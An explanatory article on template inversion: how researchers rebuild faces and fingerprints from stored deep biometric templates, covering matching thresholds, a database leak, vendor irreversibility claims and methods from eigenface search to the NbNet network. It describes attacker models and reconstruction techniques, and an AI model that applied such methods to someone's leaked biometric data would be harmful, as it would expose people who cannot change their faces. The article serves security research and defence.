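# Reconstructing faces and fingerprints from deep biometric templates

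## What a biometric system stores, and why it was thought safe

Biometric recognition means recognising people automatically by their bodies, most often by the face or fingerprint. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to check new customers, and some offices use it to open doors. A system could store a photograph or fingerprint scan of each person, but most store a template instead, which is the data that the system compares with each new scan. In newer systems, the template is usually a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. Researchers call this a deep template, or an embedding.

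Companies have long told their users that nobody can turn the numbers in a template back into a face or a fingerprint. A stolen database of templates would then be of little use, but if the companies are wrong, the thief could recover images of people who cannot change their faces as they would a password. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, reconstructed face images from deep templates, and a recognition system often accepted them. Template inversion means producing, from a template, an image that the system would match to that template.

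### Enrolment and matching

Microsoft explains its Face API, a cloud service that recognises faces for other companies' software, with the example of a bank that lets people open accounts from home. The bank has a photograph of the customer from her identity document. A feature extractor, usually a neural network, turns the photograph into a template, which the system stores under a random identifier. This step is called enrolment. Later the customer takes a selfie in the banking app, and the same extractor turns it into a second template. The system then computes a similarity score, a single number that rises as the two templates become more alike, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. In Microsoft's example the threshold is 0.5 and the score is 0.6, so the two faces count as one person. Microsoft warns customers that the score is not a probability, so 0.9 does not mean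 a 90% chance that the faces match. Microsoft deletes each image after converting it and keeps only the template.

One common score is cosine similarity, which Mai and colleagues used. It treats each template as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For templates a and b,

score(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. Templates of only two numbers are enough to see it work. Let the customer's stored template be (0.6, 0.8) and her selfie's (0.8, 0.6). Both arrows have length 1, so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger whose selfie gives (0.96, −0.28) scores about 0.35 against the same stored template. Real templates are longer but still small. Tangari, Keskar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial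 Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations*, give 128 bytes for a face and 200 bytes for a fingerprint as examples.

Some products make their templates differently. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, the face sign-in on Windows 10 finds the eyes, nose and mouth, checks that the user is facing the camera to within 15 degrees, and takes thousands of samples around those points to build a template that is, at its simplest, a histogram of light and dark differences. As at the bank, the computer stores this template, makes a new one at each sign-in, and checks whether the similarity between the two passes a threshold. Experiments on deep templates therefore apply less directly to a system like this than to one that uses a neural network to extract its templates.

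### Thresholds and errors

No threshold separates matches from non-matches perfectly, because the extractor sometimes produces similar templates for two strangers or dissimilar templates for two photographs of the same person. The false acceptance rate (FAR), which some papers call the false match rate, is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it accepts.

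Mai and colleagues give thresholds for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of face photographs. A threshold of 0.51 gave a FAR of 0.1%, and a threshold of 0.38 gave a FAR of 1.0%. So out of 10,000 comparisons between strangers, the stricter setting accepts about 10 and the looser one about 100. Suppose the same system also runs 1,000 comparisons, each between two photographs of the same person, and 950 of them score above 0.51. Its TAR is then 95% at a FAR of 0.1%, and it has wrongly rejected 50 comparisons. Lowering the threshold to 0.38 would accept some of those 50, but it would also accept ten times as many strangers. A TAR therefore means little without the FAR at which it was measured.

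Consumer devices run at much stricter settings. For Windows Hello, Microsoft reports a FAR below 1 in 100,000 and a TAR above 95% with one enrolled user, and it raises the threshold when more people enrol on the same machine. Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology* puts the chance that a stranger's finger matches one enrolled finger at 1 in 50,000 and allows five failed attempts before requiring the password. A stranger who uses all five therefore has a chance of at most about 1 in 10,000. These false-match figures measure how often a stranger matches by accident, and they don't show how well the system resists someone who uses the stored template to make a matching image.

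### When a database stands open

An attacker needs a template first, and databases do leak. The best-known case is BioStar 2, a web platform from the manufacturer Suprema that controls building access by face and fingerprint. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) reports that a team led by Noam Rotem and Ran Locar found its database on 5 August 2019 and could read it with an ordinary browser. The team could access 27.8 million records, or 23 gigabytes of data. Over a million were fingerprint records, and the rest included facial recognition data, pictures of users, home addresses and plain-text passwords. One gym chain in India and Sri Lanka accounted for 113,796 user records with fingerprints. The team wrote to the company on 7 August, and the company closed the hole on 13 August.

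Accounts differ on what those fingerprint records contained. vpnMentor wrote that BioStar 2 was saving people's actual fingerprints, while Tangari and colleagues cite the same leak as a case of exposed templates. Suprema said in a statement printed in Biometric Update's *Millions of unencrypted biometric fingerprint and face records exposed to web* that it was investigating and might later correct errors in the press reports. The difference matters because leaked images would have done their full harm on the day of the leak, whereas the harm from leaked templates depends on whether anyone can reverse them.

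vpnMentor advised Suprema to store instead a "hash" of each fingerprint that nobody could reverse-engineer. A hash is a scrambled value of the kind that websites keep in place of passwords, and it does not carry over simply to fingerprints, because two scans of one finger never give exactly the same data. The advice does show how widely people share the belief that a numerical version of a body part is safe to lose, even people who hunt for leaks. Exposures have continued since. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* reported in August 2026 that a researcher had found an open 450-gigabyte database at ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service. Those were photographs. An obvious lesson from a leak of photographs is to keep templates and throw the photographs away, which helps only as far as the templates resist reversal.

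### The argument for default security

The case for treating templates as safe by default has four premises.

1. The template holds too little to rebuild the image it came from.
2. Whoever steals the template does not have the feature extractor that made it, and without the extractor the numbers mean nothing.
3. Any image that somebody did make from a template would be an invention, a plausible face or finger and not the person's own.
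4. A recognition system would not accept such an image.

From these it follows that an operator can store templates without special protection.

Companies tend to state only parts of this argument. TimeTec, a vendor whose software enrols users by their faces, comes closest to making it in full, saying that its template is "non-reversible to the original image, thus, it cannot be used elsewhere". Vendors have more often acted on the conclusion than stated it. Mai and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, to their knowledge, almost all face recognition vendors stored templates without template protection, meaning methods that change or encrypt a template so that it can still be matched but is hard to reverse. Some vendors did protect templates with special hardware. Apple and Microsoft both encrypt templates on their devices, so neither relies on irreversibility alone.

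The premises concern two different harms. To impersonate an account holder, a thief needs a template with enough information, some knowledge of the extractor, and a reconstruction that the system accepts, whether or not it looks like the account holder to a human. A thief who wants to learn what a stranger looks like needs a faithful picture, but does not need a system to accept it. An experiment can therefore disprove the fourth premise without disproving the third, or the reverse.

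Templates were thought to hold too little information to reconstruct a face, and the simplest argument for this compares sizes. A colour picture of 160 by 160 pixels, the size Mai and colleagues used, takes 160 × 160 × 3 = 76,800 bytes before compression, which is 600 times the size of a 128-byte face template. Many different pictures must therefore share any one template, and it is impossible to determine from the template alone which of them produced it.

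Apple's *Biometric security*, part of the company's technical guide to its devices, gives a more specific version of this premise for fingerprints. The device keeps the Touch ID scan in encrypted memory while analyzing it, then discards it. The analysis maps the angles at which the ridges flow and produces a map of nodes. Apple calls this "a lossy process" because it discards the minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, which anyone would need to reconstruct the print. This is the strongest form of the premise because Apple names the missing information rather than only asserting that some is missing. It also implies that systems that store minutiae keep the data Apple considers necessary to reconstruct a fingerprint, although their templates were once thought safe too.

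To tell one person from 99,999 others, a template has to keep whatever sets that person's face apart, so what it discards may be mostly background, lighting and pose. The 600-fold reduction in size therefore doesn't show how much of the face is lost, which has to be tested by experiment.

A template is a list of numbers that only works with the program that produced it, called an extractor. Two different extractors turn the same photograph into two unrelated lists. A thief who has one of the lists but neither program therefore seems unable to interpret it. Microsoft's identity team wrote in a blog post that Windows Hello ties each template to the device that captured it, so that even a template taken from a compromised device is "useless elsewhere". TimeTec says it keeps templates in a proprietary format that only its own software can read. Apple says that nobody can use Touch ID data to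 match against other fingerprint databases.

Keeping the extractor from attackers works better for some systems than for others. A phone maker can store it inside its own chips, but a company that sells face recognition to other companies has to give them access to it. Mai and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker could buy the developer's kit.

One argument for the safety of templates is that a program trained to draw faces from them might invent a convincing face that belongs to nobody, because it has to fill in whatever the template lacks from the faces it saw in training. Companies rely on this argument in how they word their statements. Apple tells Touch ID users that "It isn't possible for someone to reverse engineer your actual fingerprint image", and Microsoft writes of the Face API that "the original images cannot be reconstructed based on a facial template". Read strictly,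 both sentences are true as long as the rebuilt image differs at all from the original, because "actual" and "original" refer to the picture itself. Most users will take them to mean that nobody can get their face or fingerprint back, which is a much stronger claim.

A system could be expected to refuse a reconstructed image for two reasons. The image's score might fall short of the threshold, or the sensor might detect a picture rather than a living person. Microsoft and Apple focus mostly on the second reason. Microsoft's *Windows Hello for Business* describes infrared cameras that reliably distinguish a photograph or scan from a living person, and Microsoft tells home users that Windows Hello checks "it's really you, not just an image of you". Apple's Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map of the face, and it randomizes the order of its captures to defeat replayed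 recordings. According to Microsoft, an optional Windows 11 layer called Enhanced Sign-in Security also protects against someone who bypasses the camera and feeds a sample straight into the computer.

These defences depend on the sensor and the device around it. A bank that checks selfies from ordinary phone cameras has no infrared dots to use, and the Face API lets customers leave out the check for a living person. Mai and colleagues assume that the attacker can put an image directly into the extractor, so their experiments measure match scores and do not test the camera's defences.

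### How the companies' wording has moved

Tangari and colleagues open their paper with statements from Apple and Microsoft, which they treat as claims to be tested. Apple's *Touch ID & Privacy* (2025) still repeats the Touch ID sentence word for word, beside assurances that the data stay encrypted in the Secure Enclave, a separate protected processor, and never leave the device. The Apple statement they quote about Face ID claims less. It says that the device discards face images once it has computed the mathematical representation, but it does not promise that the representation is irreversible. This difference matters because Face ID matches faces with neural networks, which the inversion experiments attack. Apple describes the Touch ID template as a map of nodes, so a result on deep fingerprint templates does not by itself refute Apple's sentence.

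Microsoft has changed at least part of its wording. Older Windows Hello documentation, quoted by Tangari and colleagues, went further than Apple by stating that stolen biometric data "cannot be converted back into a raw biometric sample" that the sensor would recognise. This is a stronger claim than saying that the original image cannot be recovered, because any image that fooled the sensor would disprove it. The sentence is missing from a 2025 copy of Microsoft's overview of Windows Hello for Business, which instead argues that the data are safe because they stay on the device, leaving no central store to attack. Microsoft's FAQ adds that the templates are kept in an encrypted database, with a separate key for each sensor.

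Microsoft's current note on the Face API says that nobody can reconstruct the original images from a template, in nearly the same words the company used with customers in March 2019. Because the Face API is a cloud service, Microsoft cannot argue that its templates are safe because they are stored locally. Some of them also do not expire until the customer deletes them. Protecting these templates therefore depends more on irreversibility than it does in Windows Hello, where Microsoft no longer mentions it.

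### Whether a template is biometric data in law

A company that is convinced templates are safe may still have to treat them with care, because their legal status does not depend on whether anyone can reverse them. Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A face template fits this definition closely, because technical processing produces it and its purpose is to confirm identity.

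Microsoft's documentation also treats face templates as biometric data. The note that calls templates irreversible tells customers to give notice, obtain consent and delete biometric data as the law requires, and refers them to Article 4 for the definition. Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Face* provides a disclosure for customers to give their users, which says that Microsoft processes "users' biometric data" and may store face templates to do so.

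People sometimes confuse the legal question with the technical one. In the Microsoft forum thread *Windows Hello for Business*, melbar4 (2021) asked how an organisation could collect the explicit consent it might need under Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. One reply quoted Microsoft's documentation, including the assurance that nobody could convert the stored data back into a usable sample. That assurance is about theft and doesn't answer the question about consent, because the organisation would need a legal basis even for a perfectly irreversible template.

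### Testing a rebuilt image

To test the fourth premise, researchers rebuild images from templates and feed them to the recognition system as new scans. Here the TAR has a slightly different meaning, the share of rebuilt images that the system accepts. Researchers run two tests because the result depends heavily on what the rebuilt image has to match.

In the same-image test, or type-I attack, the system compares the rebuilt image with the picture its template came from. This resembles a thief trying to get into the system whose database leaked. In the same-person test, or type-II attack, the system compares the rebuilt image with a different picture of the same person or finger. This is closer to a thief trying to get into another service, where the victim enrolled with a different picture.

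Suppose a laboratory rebuilds 200 faces and sets the match threshold at 0.51, which gives a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%. If 180 of the rebuilt faces score above the threshold against their source photographs, the true accept rate (TAR) in the same-image test is 90%. If 110 score above it against other photographs of the same people, the TAR in the same-person test is 55%. A rebuilt face that scores 0.64 against its source and 0.45 against a second photograph passes the first test and fails the second, but it would pass both at a looser threshold of 0.38.

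The same-person test is usually harder, because part of a rebuilt image's score can come from details of one photograph, such as the tilt of the head or the light on one cheek. Those details help the image match the source photograph but do little to help it match a second one of the same person. A rate that looks middling can still be alarming when compared with the FAR. At a FAR of 0.1%, a random stranger's photograph is accepted about once in a thousand tries, so the 55% in this example is 550 times the rate expected by chance.

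## What it means to invert a template

The first premise of the argument for default security is that a template holds too little to rebuild the picture it came from. Taken literally, this is true, because many pictures share each template. Google's face recognition network FaceNet turns a face into 128 numbers, and *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) found that storing each number in a single byte did not reduce accuracy. A byte can take 256 values, so there are 256^76,800 possible colour pictures of 160 by 160 pixels and only 256^128 possible templates. On average, 256^76,672 pictures share each template.

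Inverting a template means finding an input that the system accepts, which need not be the original. Suppose a system looks at two pixels, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and stores only their average. If the original pixels are 96 and 104, it stores 100. There are 201 pairs with that average, from (0, 200) to (200, 0), and nobody can tell from the average which pair was the original. But anyone can find a pair that fits, such as (100, 100), and a system that accepts every pair whose average is within 5 of the stored value will accept it. So a template isn't safe from inversion just because many inputs could have produced it.

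The guess (100, 100) is also close to the original, only 4 away on each pixel. This isn't pure luck, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike, and someone who knows that would prefer two similar values to (0, 200). General knowledge about pictures can replace some of the information lost in averaging. Faces are far more regular than arbitrary pictures, so this kind of guessing can recover more, though experiments are needed to show how much.

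### Why a template is not like a password hash

Websites protect passwords with a hash, a function that also discards information. A draft standard from the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, requires servers to add a random value, called a salt, to each password and hash the result before storing it. At login the server hashes what the user typed and checks that the two hashes are identical. Hashes have a fixed length and passwords can be any length, so many possible inputs share each hash, just as many pictures share each template. The hash protects the password because nobody knows a much better way to find any of those inputs than guessing one after another.

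Guessing a password from its hash is slow because a hash function maps similar inputs to very different outputs. Changing one letter of a password changes about half the bits of its hash, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. A guess that is one letter off therefore produces a hash no closer to the stored one than a random guess would, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was nearly right.

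A feature extractor has to do the opposite. Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on groups of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, to satisfy

|f(a) − f(p)|² + α < |f(a) − f(n)|²,

where f(a) and f(p) are the templates of the two photographs of the same person, f(n) is the template of the other person, and α is a safety margin. In words, two photographs of one person must lie closer together than photographs of two different people, with some room to spare. The rule doesn't force all photographs of a person onto a single point, so a template can also keep traces of the particular photograph that produced it.

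This arrangement makes recognition possible, but it also helps anyone who wants to reverse the extractor. A slightly better likeness tends to get a slightly higher score, so an attacker can tell when his guesses are improving. Nearby templates also tend to come from similar faces, so a second neural network trained on enough faces and their templates can make a sensible estimate of the face behind a new template. Training on a million passwords and their hashes would not help a network estimate the password behind a new hash.

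The same need for tolerance rules out ordinary hashing as a way to protect templates. Mai and colleagues point out that standard ciphers and hashes turn small differences between two selfies into completely different outputs. Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't solve this for long templates. Suppose each of the 128 numbers has an independent 5% chance of rounding differently between two selfies of the same person. The chance that they all round the same way is 0.95^128, or about 0.14%, so the system would reject its own customers more than 99% of the time. Coarser rounding would let more of them in, but it would also give more strangers the same hash.

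Encryption with a key allows matching that tolerates small differences between scans, but the system ordinarily has to decrypt the template first. Mai and colleagues note that it then has to guard the key, and that someone can steal the decrypted template during a login attempt. Template protection schemes try to avoid these problems, but Mai and colleagues judged that even the best were still far from practical because the trade-off between accuracy and security was too steep.

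### Optimising one picture at a time

Researchers developed the two main ways of inverting a network before anyone applied them to face templates, and they did so to find out what networks represent. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, worked on one picture at a time. They started with random noise, ran it through the network, and compared the resulting numbers with the ones they wanted to invert. They then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that reduced the difference, and repeated this until it stopped helping. Formally, they looked for the picture x that minimises

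|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² + λR(x),

where Φ is the network, Φ₀ is the list of numbers to invert, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the picture looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. One of their penalties adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is the knowledge about photographs that favoured (100, 100) over (0, 200).

They mainly studied a network that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 categories, and they inverted each of its layers in turn, using 100 test photographs. Inverting the early layers recovered nearly the whole picture. The results were photographically faithful for all the convolutional layers, which come before the last few, but grew fuzzier with depth. From the 4,096-number layers near the end, they recovered parts similar to those in the original, but not identical and not always in the right arrangement. From a single list of the last layer's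 1,000 numbers, they produced five visibly different pictures that were "practically equivalent" as inputs to the network. For a photograph of a flamingo, inverting the late layers produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes.

The last layer was also among the easiest to match. The numbers from the rebuilt pictures differed from the target by an average of 8.5% of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. So the deepest reconstructions matched the target closely but resembled the original least. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty, the numbers still matched very accurately, but the pictures hardly resembled photographs at all. An image can therefore match a network's numbers without showing a person anything useful, so a high match score is not evidence of a likeness.

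To know which way to change each pixel, the experimenter needs the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. Computing the gradient normally requires access to the network's internals.

### Training a second network to run backwards

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) ran many photographs through a fixed network to get pairs of a photograph and its list of numbers. They then trained a second network to predict the photograph from the list, minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. This training is done once, and the second network then inverts each new list in a single pass. They reported that this takes about 5 milliseconds per picture, against 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. Their method also needs only the first network's outputs, not its gradients.

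The results are blurred because of the training target. Suppose two equally common photographs share one list of numbers, and a certain pixel has the value 40 in the first and 200 in the second. If the network always outputs 40, its squared errors are 0 and 160², which total 25,600. If it outputs 120, they are 80² and 80², which total 12,800. The best output is therefore a grey that neither photograph has at that pixel. Dosovitskiy and Brox describe the output as the average of all natural images that could have produced the list, and they treat the amount of blur as a measure of how much the list leaves undetermined.

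*Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2019) replaced the average with a set of guesses, each a picture consistent with the same list. On small pictures of objects and street numbers, the guesses from a network's first layer were almost indistinguishable from the original. Guesses from a later layer varied much more, although they kept colours and the structure of objects. The guesses make the many-to-one problem visible because they differ only in what the list leaves open.

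Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered more than they expected, including the colours and rough positions of objects, even from the last layer of a similar 1,000-category network. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures were sharper but had lost both. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple, once in green and once in blue, they could reconstruct the right colour each time. Most of this information was in the small scores for categories outside the network's top five guesses. They also set every non-zero value in one layer of 4,096 numbers to the same constant, and the reconstructed picture hardly changed, so nearly all the information was in which numbers were zero. Storing a list of numbers more coarsely therefore does not necessarily prevent someone from reconstructing the picture.

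Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted older, hand-designed descriptions of images, computed from greyscale copies. The second network coloured grass, sky and sea correctly, left some people grey, and occasionally picked a wrong colour. These colours cannot have been in the list. The network had learned from its training photographs what things usually look like, which gives some support to the third premise, that a rebuilt face would be an invention.

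These findings don't carry over directly to face templates. The network they studied had never learned to ignore lighting, and its shortest list has 1,000 numbers, about eight times as many as FaceNet's. They did show that a network's output can keep far more of the picture than its task requires. Both approaches are still in use. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tests a way of removing identity information from image representations against two published attacks that search for a face, a third that uses a trained generator, and a fourth that reverses the scores algebraically.

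### How a network enlarges a list into a picture

A network that inverts a template has to turn a short list of numbers into a large grid of pixels, usually with transposed convolutions. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across a picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products, so a patch of pixels becomes one number. A transposed convolution instead spreads each number over a patch. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as multiplying the whole kernel by each input number, placing the results at shifted positions in a larger grid, and adding them where they overlap.

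With a 2-by-2 input whose rows are (1, 2) and (0, 3), and a 2-by-2 kernel whose rows are (1, 0) and (2, 1), the output is a 3-by-3 grid.

- The input 1 places rows (1, 0) and (2, 1) in the top left corner.
- The input 2 places rows (2, 0) and (4, 2) in the top right corner.
- The input 0 adds nothing.
- The input 3 places rows (3, 0) and (6, 3) in the bottom right corner.

All of these overlap in the middle cell, which gets 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. The complete output has rows (1, 2, 0), (2, 8, 2) and (0, 6, 3).

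Moving the copies two cells apart instead of one makes the output grow faster. With i numbers along each side of the input, a kernel of width k and a step of s, the output has s × (i − 1) + k numbers along each side. The example gives 1 × 1 + 2 = 3, and a step of two would give 4, double the input's width. A stack of such layers can enlarge a small grid to the size of a picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox's network for the last layer began with a 4-by-4 grid and doubled its width and height five times, to 128 by 128 pixels. Training sets the weights in the kernels, so the network learns which patterns to lay down for which numbers.

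Many papers call this operation a deconvolution, and networks built from it deconvolutional networks. In mathematics a deconvolution undoes a convolution, but this operation doesn't. Convolving the 3-by-3 output with the same kernel gives (13, 20) and (8, 23), not the original (1, 2) and (0, 3). Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, advise against the name because the operation recovers the shape of the earlier grid but not necessarily its contents. The documentation for *ConvTranspose2d*, the PyTorch library's version of the operation, has a similar warning.

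The name "deconvolutional network" causes a second confusion, with a visualisation method called DeconvNet. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) surveys ways of visualising networks and lists DeconvNet separately from network inversion. DeconvNet shows which parts of a given photograph activated a particular unit in a network. Dosovitskiy and Brox stress that it depends on extra information saved while the photograph passed through the network, which somebody holding only a template wouldn't have. The deconvolutional networks used to reconstruct faces can invert a template because of what they learned in training, and transposed convolutions are only their means of producing the image.

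### Template inversion and model inversion

Model inversion is a different attack with a similar name. It starts from a classifier, a network trained to assign labels, and searches for a typical training example of one label. Suppose a company trains a network to recognise its forty employees by name. An attacker who has the network and one employee's name searches for a face that the network would label with that name most confidently. The employee's photographs were in the training data, and the attacker hopes that the network retains some information about them.

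In template inversion, the attacker starts from the numbers computed from one photograph. The person in it need not have appeared in any training data, and usually hasn't. The information leaks from the stored record, whereas in model inversion it leaks from the network itself.

A template describes an individual picture in much more detail than a label, which only identifies its category. An experiment in Dosovitskiy and Brox's supplement shows the difference, although they weren't studying attacks. They switched on the unit for one category in the last layer, set all the others to zero, and inverted the result. For "apple", the image looked more like the average of all the apple photographs than a typical apple. Inverting the full list of 1,000 numbers had recovered the colours and layout of one specific photograph.

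Authors do not always distinguish template inversion from model inversion. *DiffMI* (2025) rebuilds faces from embeddings, which is template inversion, but calls it model inversion throughout. It also notes that people often view embeddings as anonymised or non-invertible, so this premise was still common eight years after Mai and colleagues' experiments.

### The first faces from FaceNet

Zhmoginov and Sandler (2016), in *Inverting face embeddings with convolutional neural networks*, applied both approaches to FaceNet's 128-number templates. Many images fit any given template, and most of them aren't realistic faces but look like random noise or scattered fragments of faces at odd angles. To steer the search towards a face, they added a smoothness penalty and a guiding image, a photograph or drawing of another face that set the pose and expression.

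Giving the guiding image too much weight made the result almost indistinguishable from it, while giving it too little left the result in fragments. When the guide differed from the target person in gender or nationality, the result could look like the guide with a few of the target's features, so anyone judging such a picture has to check whether it shows the target or the guide.

Zhmoginov and Sandler found that a closer template match did not always produce a face that people judged better. When they strengthened the smoothness penalty, the rebuilt face's template moved further from the target, but the face became easier to recognise. They also trained a second network to rebuild faces in one pass. The step-by-step search got significantly closer to the target templates, but people found the second network's pictures better.

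They trained this second network to produce faces whose FaceNet templates were close to the target templates, without using pairs of photographs and templates. This training requires FaceNet's gradients, so an attacker who could only feed pictures in and read templates out could not have used this method.

Zhmoginov and Sandler measured the second network on 100 templates. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt face and its target averaged between 0.75 and 0.83, depending on the network's size and settings. Two real photographs of one person typically score about 0.6 on FaceNet, so by this measure the rebuilt faces were closer to the stored template than another photograph of the person would be. They concluded that the template is mostly "complete", meaning it holds enough information to rebuild a recognisable face.

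Both parts of that conclusion need qualification. An average does not show how many of the 100 faces would have fallen below a threshold, and Zhmoginov and Sandler set no threshold and reported no false acceptance rate. They also compared each face only with the template it came from, never with a second photograph. For recognisability they relied on pictures of famous people, such as Albert Einstein and Barack Obama, chosen so that readers would recognise the results. Readers who already know a face and see the original beside the reconstruction are likely to judge the likeness generously.

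*Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* (Cole, Belanger and colleagues, 2017) avoids much of the many-to-one problem by reconstructing one standard portrait of each face, seen from the front, evenly lit and with a neutral expression. It doesn't try to recover the original pose, lighting and expression, which FaceNet largely ignores. Many photographs share a template, but a person has roughly one such portrait, so the relation between template and portrait is nearly one-to-one. An attacker who wants to know what someone looks like loses little by this.

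Cole and colleagues' network predicts the positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, separately from the skin's colours and texture, then warps the texture to fit the landmarks. It produced plausible portraits from photographs of people in sunglasses or hats, from black-and-white pictures and from paintings. Features from another recognition network, VGG-Face, gave similar results. They wanted the portraits for three-dimensional avatars and for correcting the colours in photographs.

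Cole and colleagues ran one test that resembles an attack. They rebuilt faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, the public collection that Mai and colleagues also used, and compared each rebuilt face's template with that of the original photograph. The distance was always below 1.242, the threshold under which Schroff and colleagues had treated two faces as the same person. When Cole and colleagues left FaceNet's own score out of the training, about 2% of the rebuilt faces exceeded that distance.

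The perfect result is less impressive because Cole and colleagues compared each portrait only with its source photograph, and judged the match with the same network whose score they had trained their model to raise. *From Measurement to Mitigation*, by contrast, scores rebuilt faces with a separate recognition network. The threshold was also lenient, because Schroff and colleagues had picked it to classify the most pairs correctly, not to keep strangers out at a strict false acceptance rate. Cole and colleagues also started from a layer of 1,024 numbers inside FaceNet, eight times as many as the 128 in its final template, so their portraits don't show what a thief could rebuild from a typical stored template.

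Mai and colleagues reviewed the two papers and remarked that neither team had set out to measure security. Their own network, NbNet, started from the final 128 numbers and needed no access to FaceNet's internals. They ran both the same-image and the same-person test on it.

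## NbNet, the deconvolutional network that rebuilt faces

NbNet is short for "neighborly de-convolutional neural network". The first version of Mai and colleagues' work, *Face Image Reconstruction from Deep Templates* (2017), used ordinary deconvolutional networks, and NbNet is the improved design in the journal article they put online in April 2018. With NbNet, they also reported the share of rebuilt faces that a system accepts at a strict, stated false acceptance rate, a figure missing from the earlier work on FaceNet. *GMoE-FTI*, by Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), lists sixteen earlier methods for inverting deep face templates, with NbNet first.

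### What the attacker has and lacks

Mai and colleagues studied an attacker who has stolen a template and wants to make a face that the same system will accept. The attacker has black-box access to the extractor, so they can feed it pictures and read the templates it produces. They also have a large collection of publicly available photographs of other people. They have no picture of the victim, don't know who else has enrolled, and can't see the extractor's internals, including its weights and gradients.

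According to the abstract, the experiments assumed no knowledge of "the target subject and the deep network". For the network, this can only mean no knowledge of its internals, because NbNet is trained on pairs of a face and its template, and someone who couldn't run the extractor would have no such pairs.

These assumptions also determined which rival methods Mai and colleagues tested. They left out Zhmoginov and Sandler's method because it needs FaceNet's gradients, and Cole and colleagues' method because it depends on selecting high-quality photographs for training. Cole and colleagues kept only about 12,000 of 2.6 million photographs, but this is a weak reason to exclude their method because an attacker can select photographs too. A better reason is that their method starts from a layer inside FaceNet, which an attacker with black-box access can't reach.

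### Attacks before deep templates

People were rebuilding faces from recognition systems well before anyone used deep networks to do it. Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, reported that vendors uniformly called it impossible or infeasible to recreate an image from a template. Their reasons were that a template records features rather than pixels, draws on only a small part of the image, takes up a few hundred bytes, and has a secret format. All but the last come down to the claim that a template holds too little information.

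Adler's program had no access to templates. It sent pictures to a recognition server, which returned only a match score, and it kept the small changes that raised the score. The changes were made of eigenfaces, standard face-like patterns that can be combined in different amounts to approximate almost any face. In the run that Adler plotted, the score rose over about 2,500 rounds from 0.72, which on that system indicated two very different people, to 0.94, a very likely match. The eyebrows, nose and mouth came to resemble the target's, while the hair, the ears and the width of the face barely changed, probably because the template didn't record them.

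Encrypting the stored template does not stop an attack of this kind, because the attack uses only scores. But Adler's evidence was limited to one plotted run and one target's pictures, with no acceptance rate over many people. The method is also slow, since every new target needs its own long series of comparisons.

In 2013 Mignon and Jurie, in *Reconstructing Faces from their Signatures using RBF Regression*, replaced the search with a formula learned from examples. They took a set of training faces and computed each one's template. To rebuild an unknown face, their method measures how far its template lies from every training template, and converts those distances into amounts of each eigenface. Leaving aside some centring of the data, the amount of eigenface k is

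aₖ = w₁ₖ √(s² + |x − x₁|²) + w₂ₖ √(s² + |x − x₂|²) + … + wₙₖ √(s² + |x − xₙ|²),

where x is the template to invert, x₁ to xₙ are the training templates, s is a fixed scale, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to the training faces. Functions of distance like these are called radial basis functions, hence the RBF in the title.

Mignon and Jurie tested the method on two collections of photographs. On FERET, a set of posed portraits made for testing face recognition, the system recognised 80% of the rebuilt faces, against 99.2% of the original photographs. On LFW, where the task was to tell whether two pictures showed the same person, accuracy fell from 82% to 71% when one picture in each pair was a rebuilt one. Guessing would have scored 50%. The rebuilt FERET faces all had the shadow of a pair of glasses, which came from the training photographs, where many people wore them.

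These experiments used hand-designed templates that counted small patterns of light and dark over a grid. Each template had 1,100 or 1,400 numbers, roughly ten times as many as FaceNet's 128. The results therefore left open whether a face could be reconstructed from a deep template, which is much shorter and trained to ignore everything but identity.

### From 128 numbers to a picture

NbNet passes the 128 numbers of a FaceNet template through six blocks, each of which uses a transposed convolution to enlarge the grid. The grid is 5 by 5 cells after the first block and doubles in width and height with each later block, reaching 160 by 160. Each block outputs a stack of these grids, called channels, which can each represent a different pattern. The first block outputs 512 channels, and every later block halves the number, leaving 16. A last convolution turns these 16 into the red, green and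 blue channels of a colour picture.

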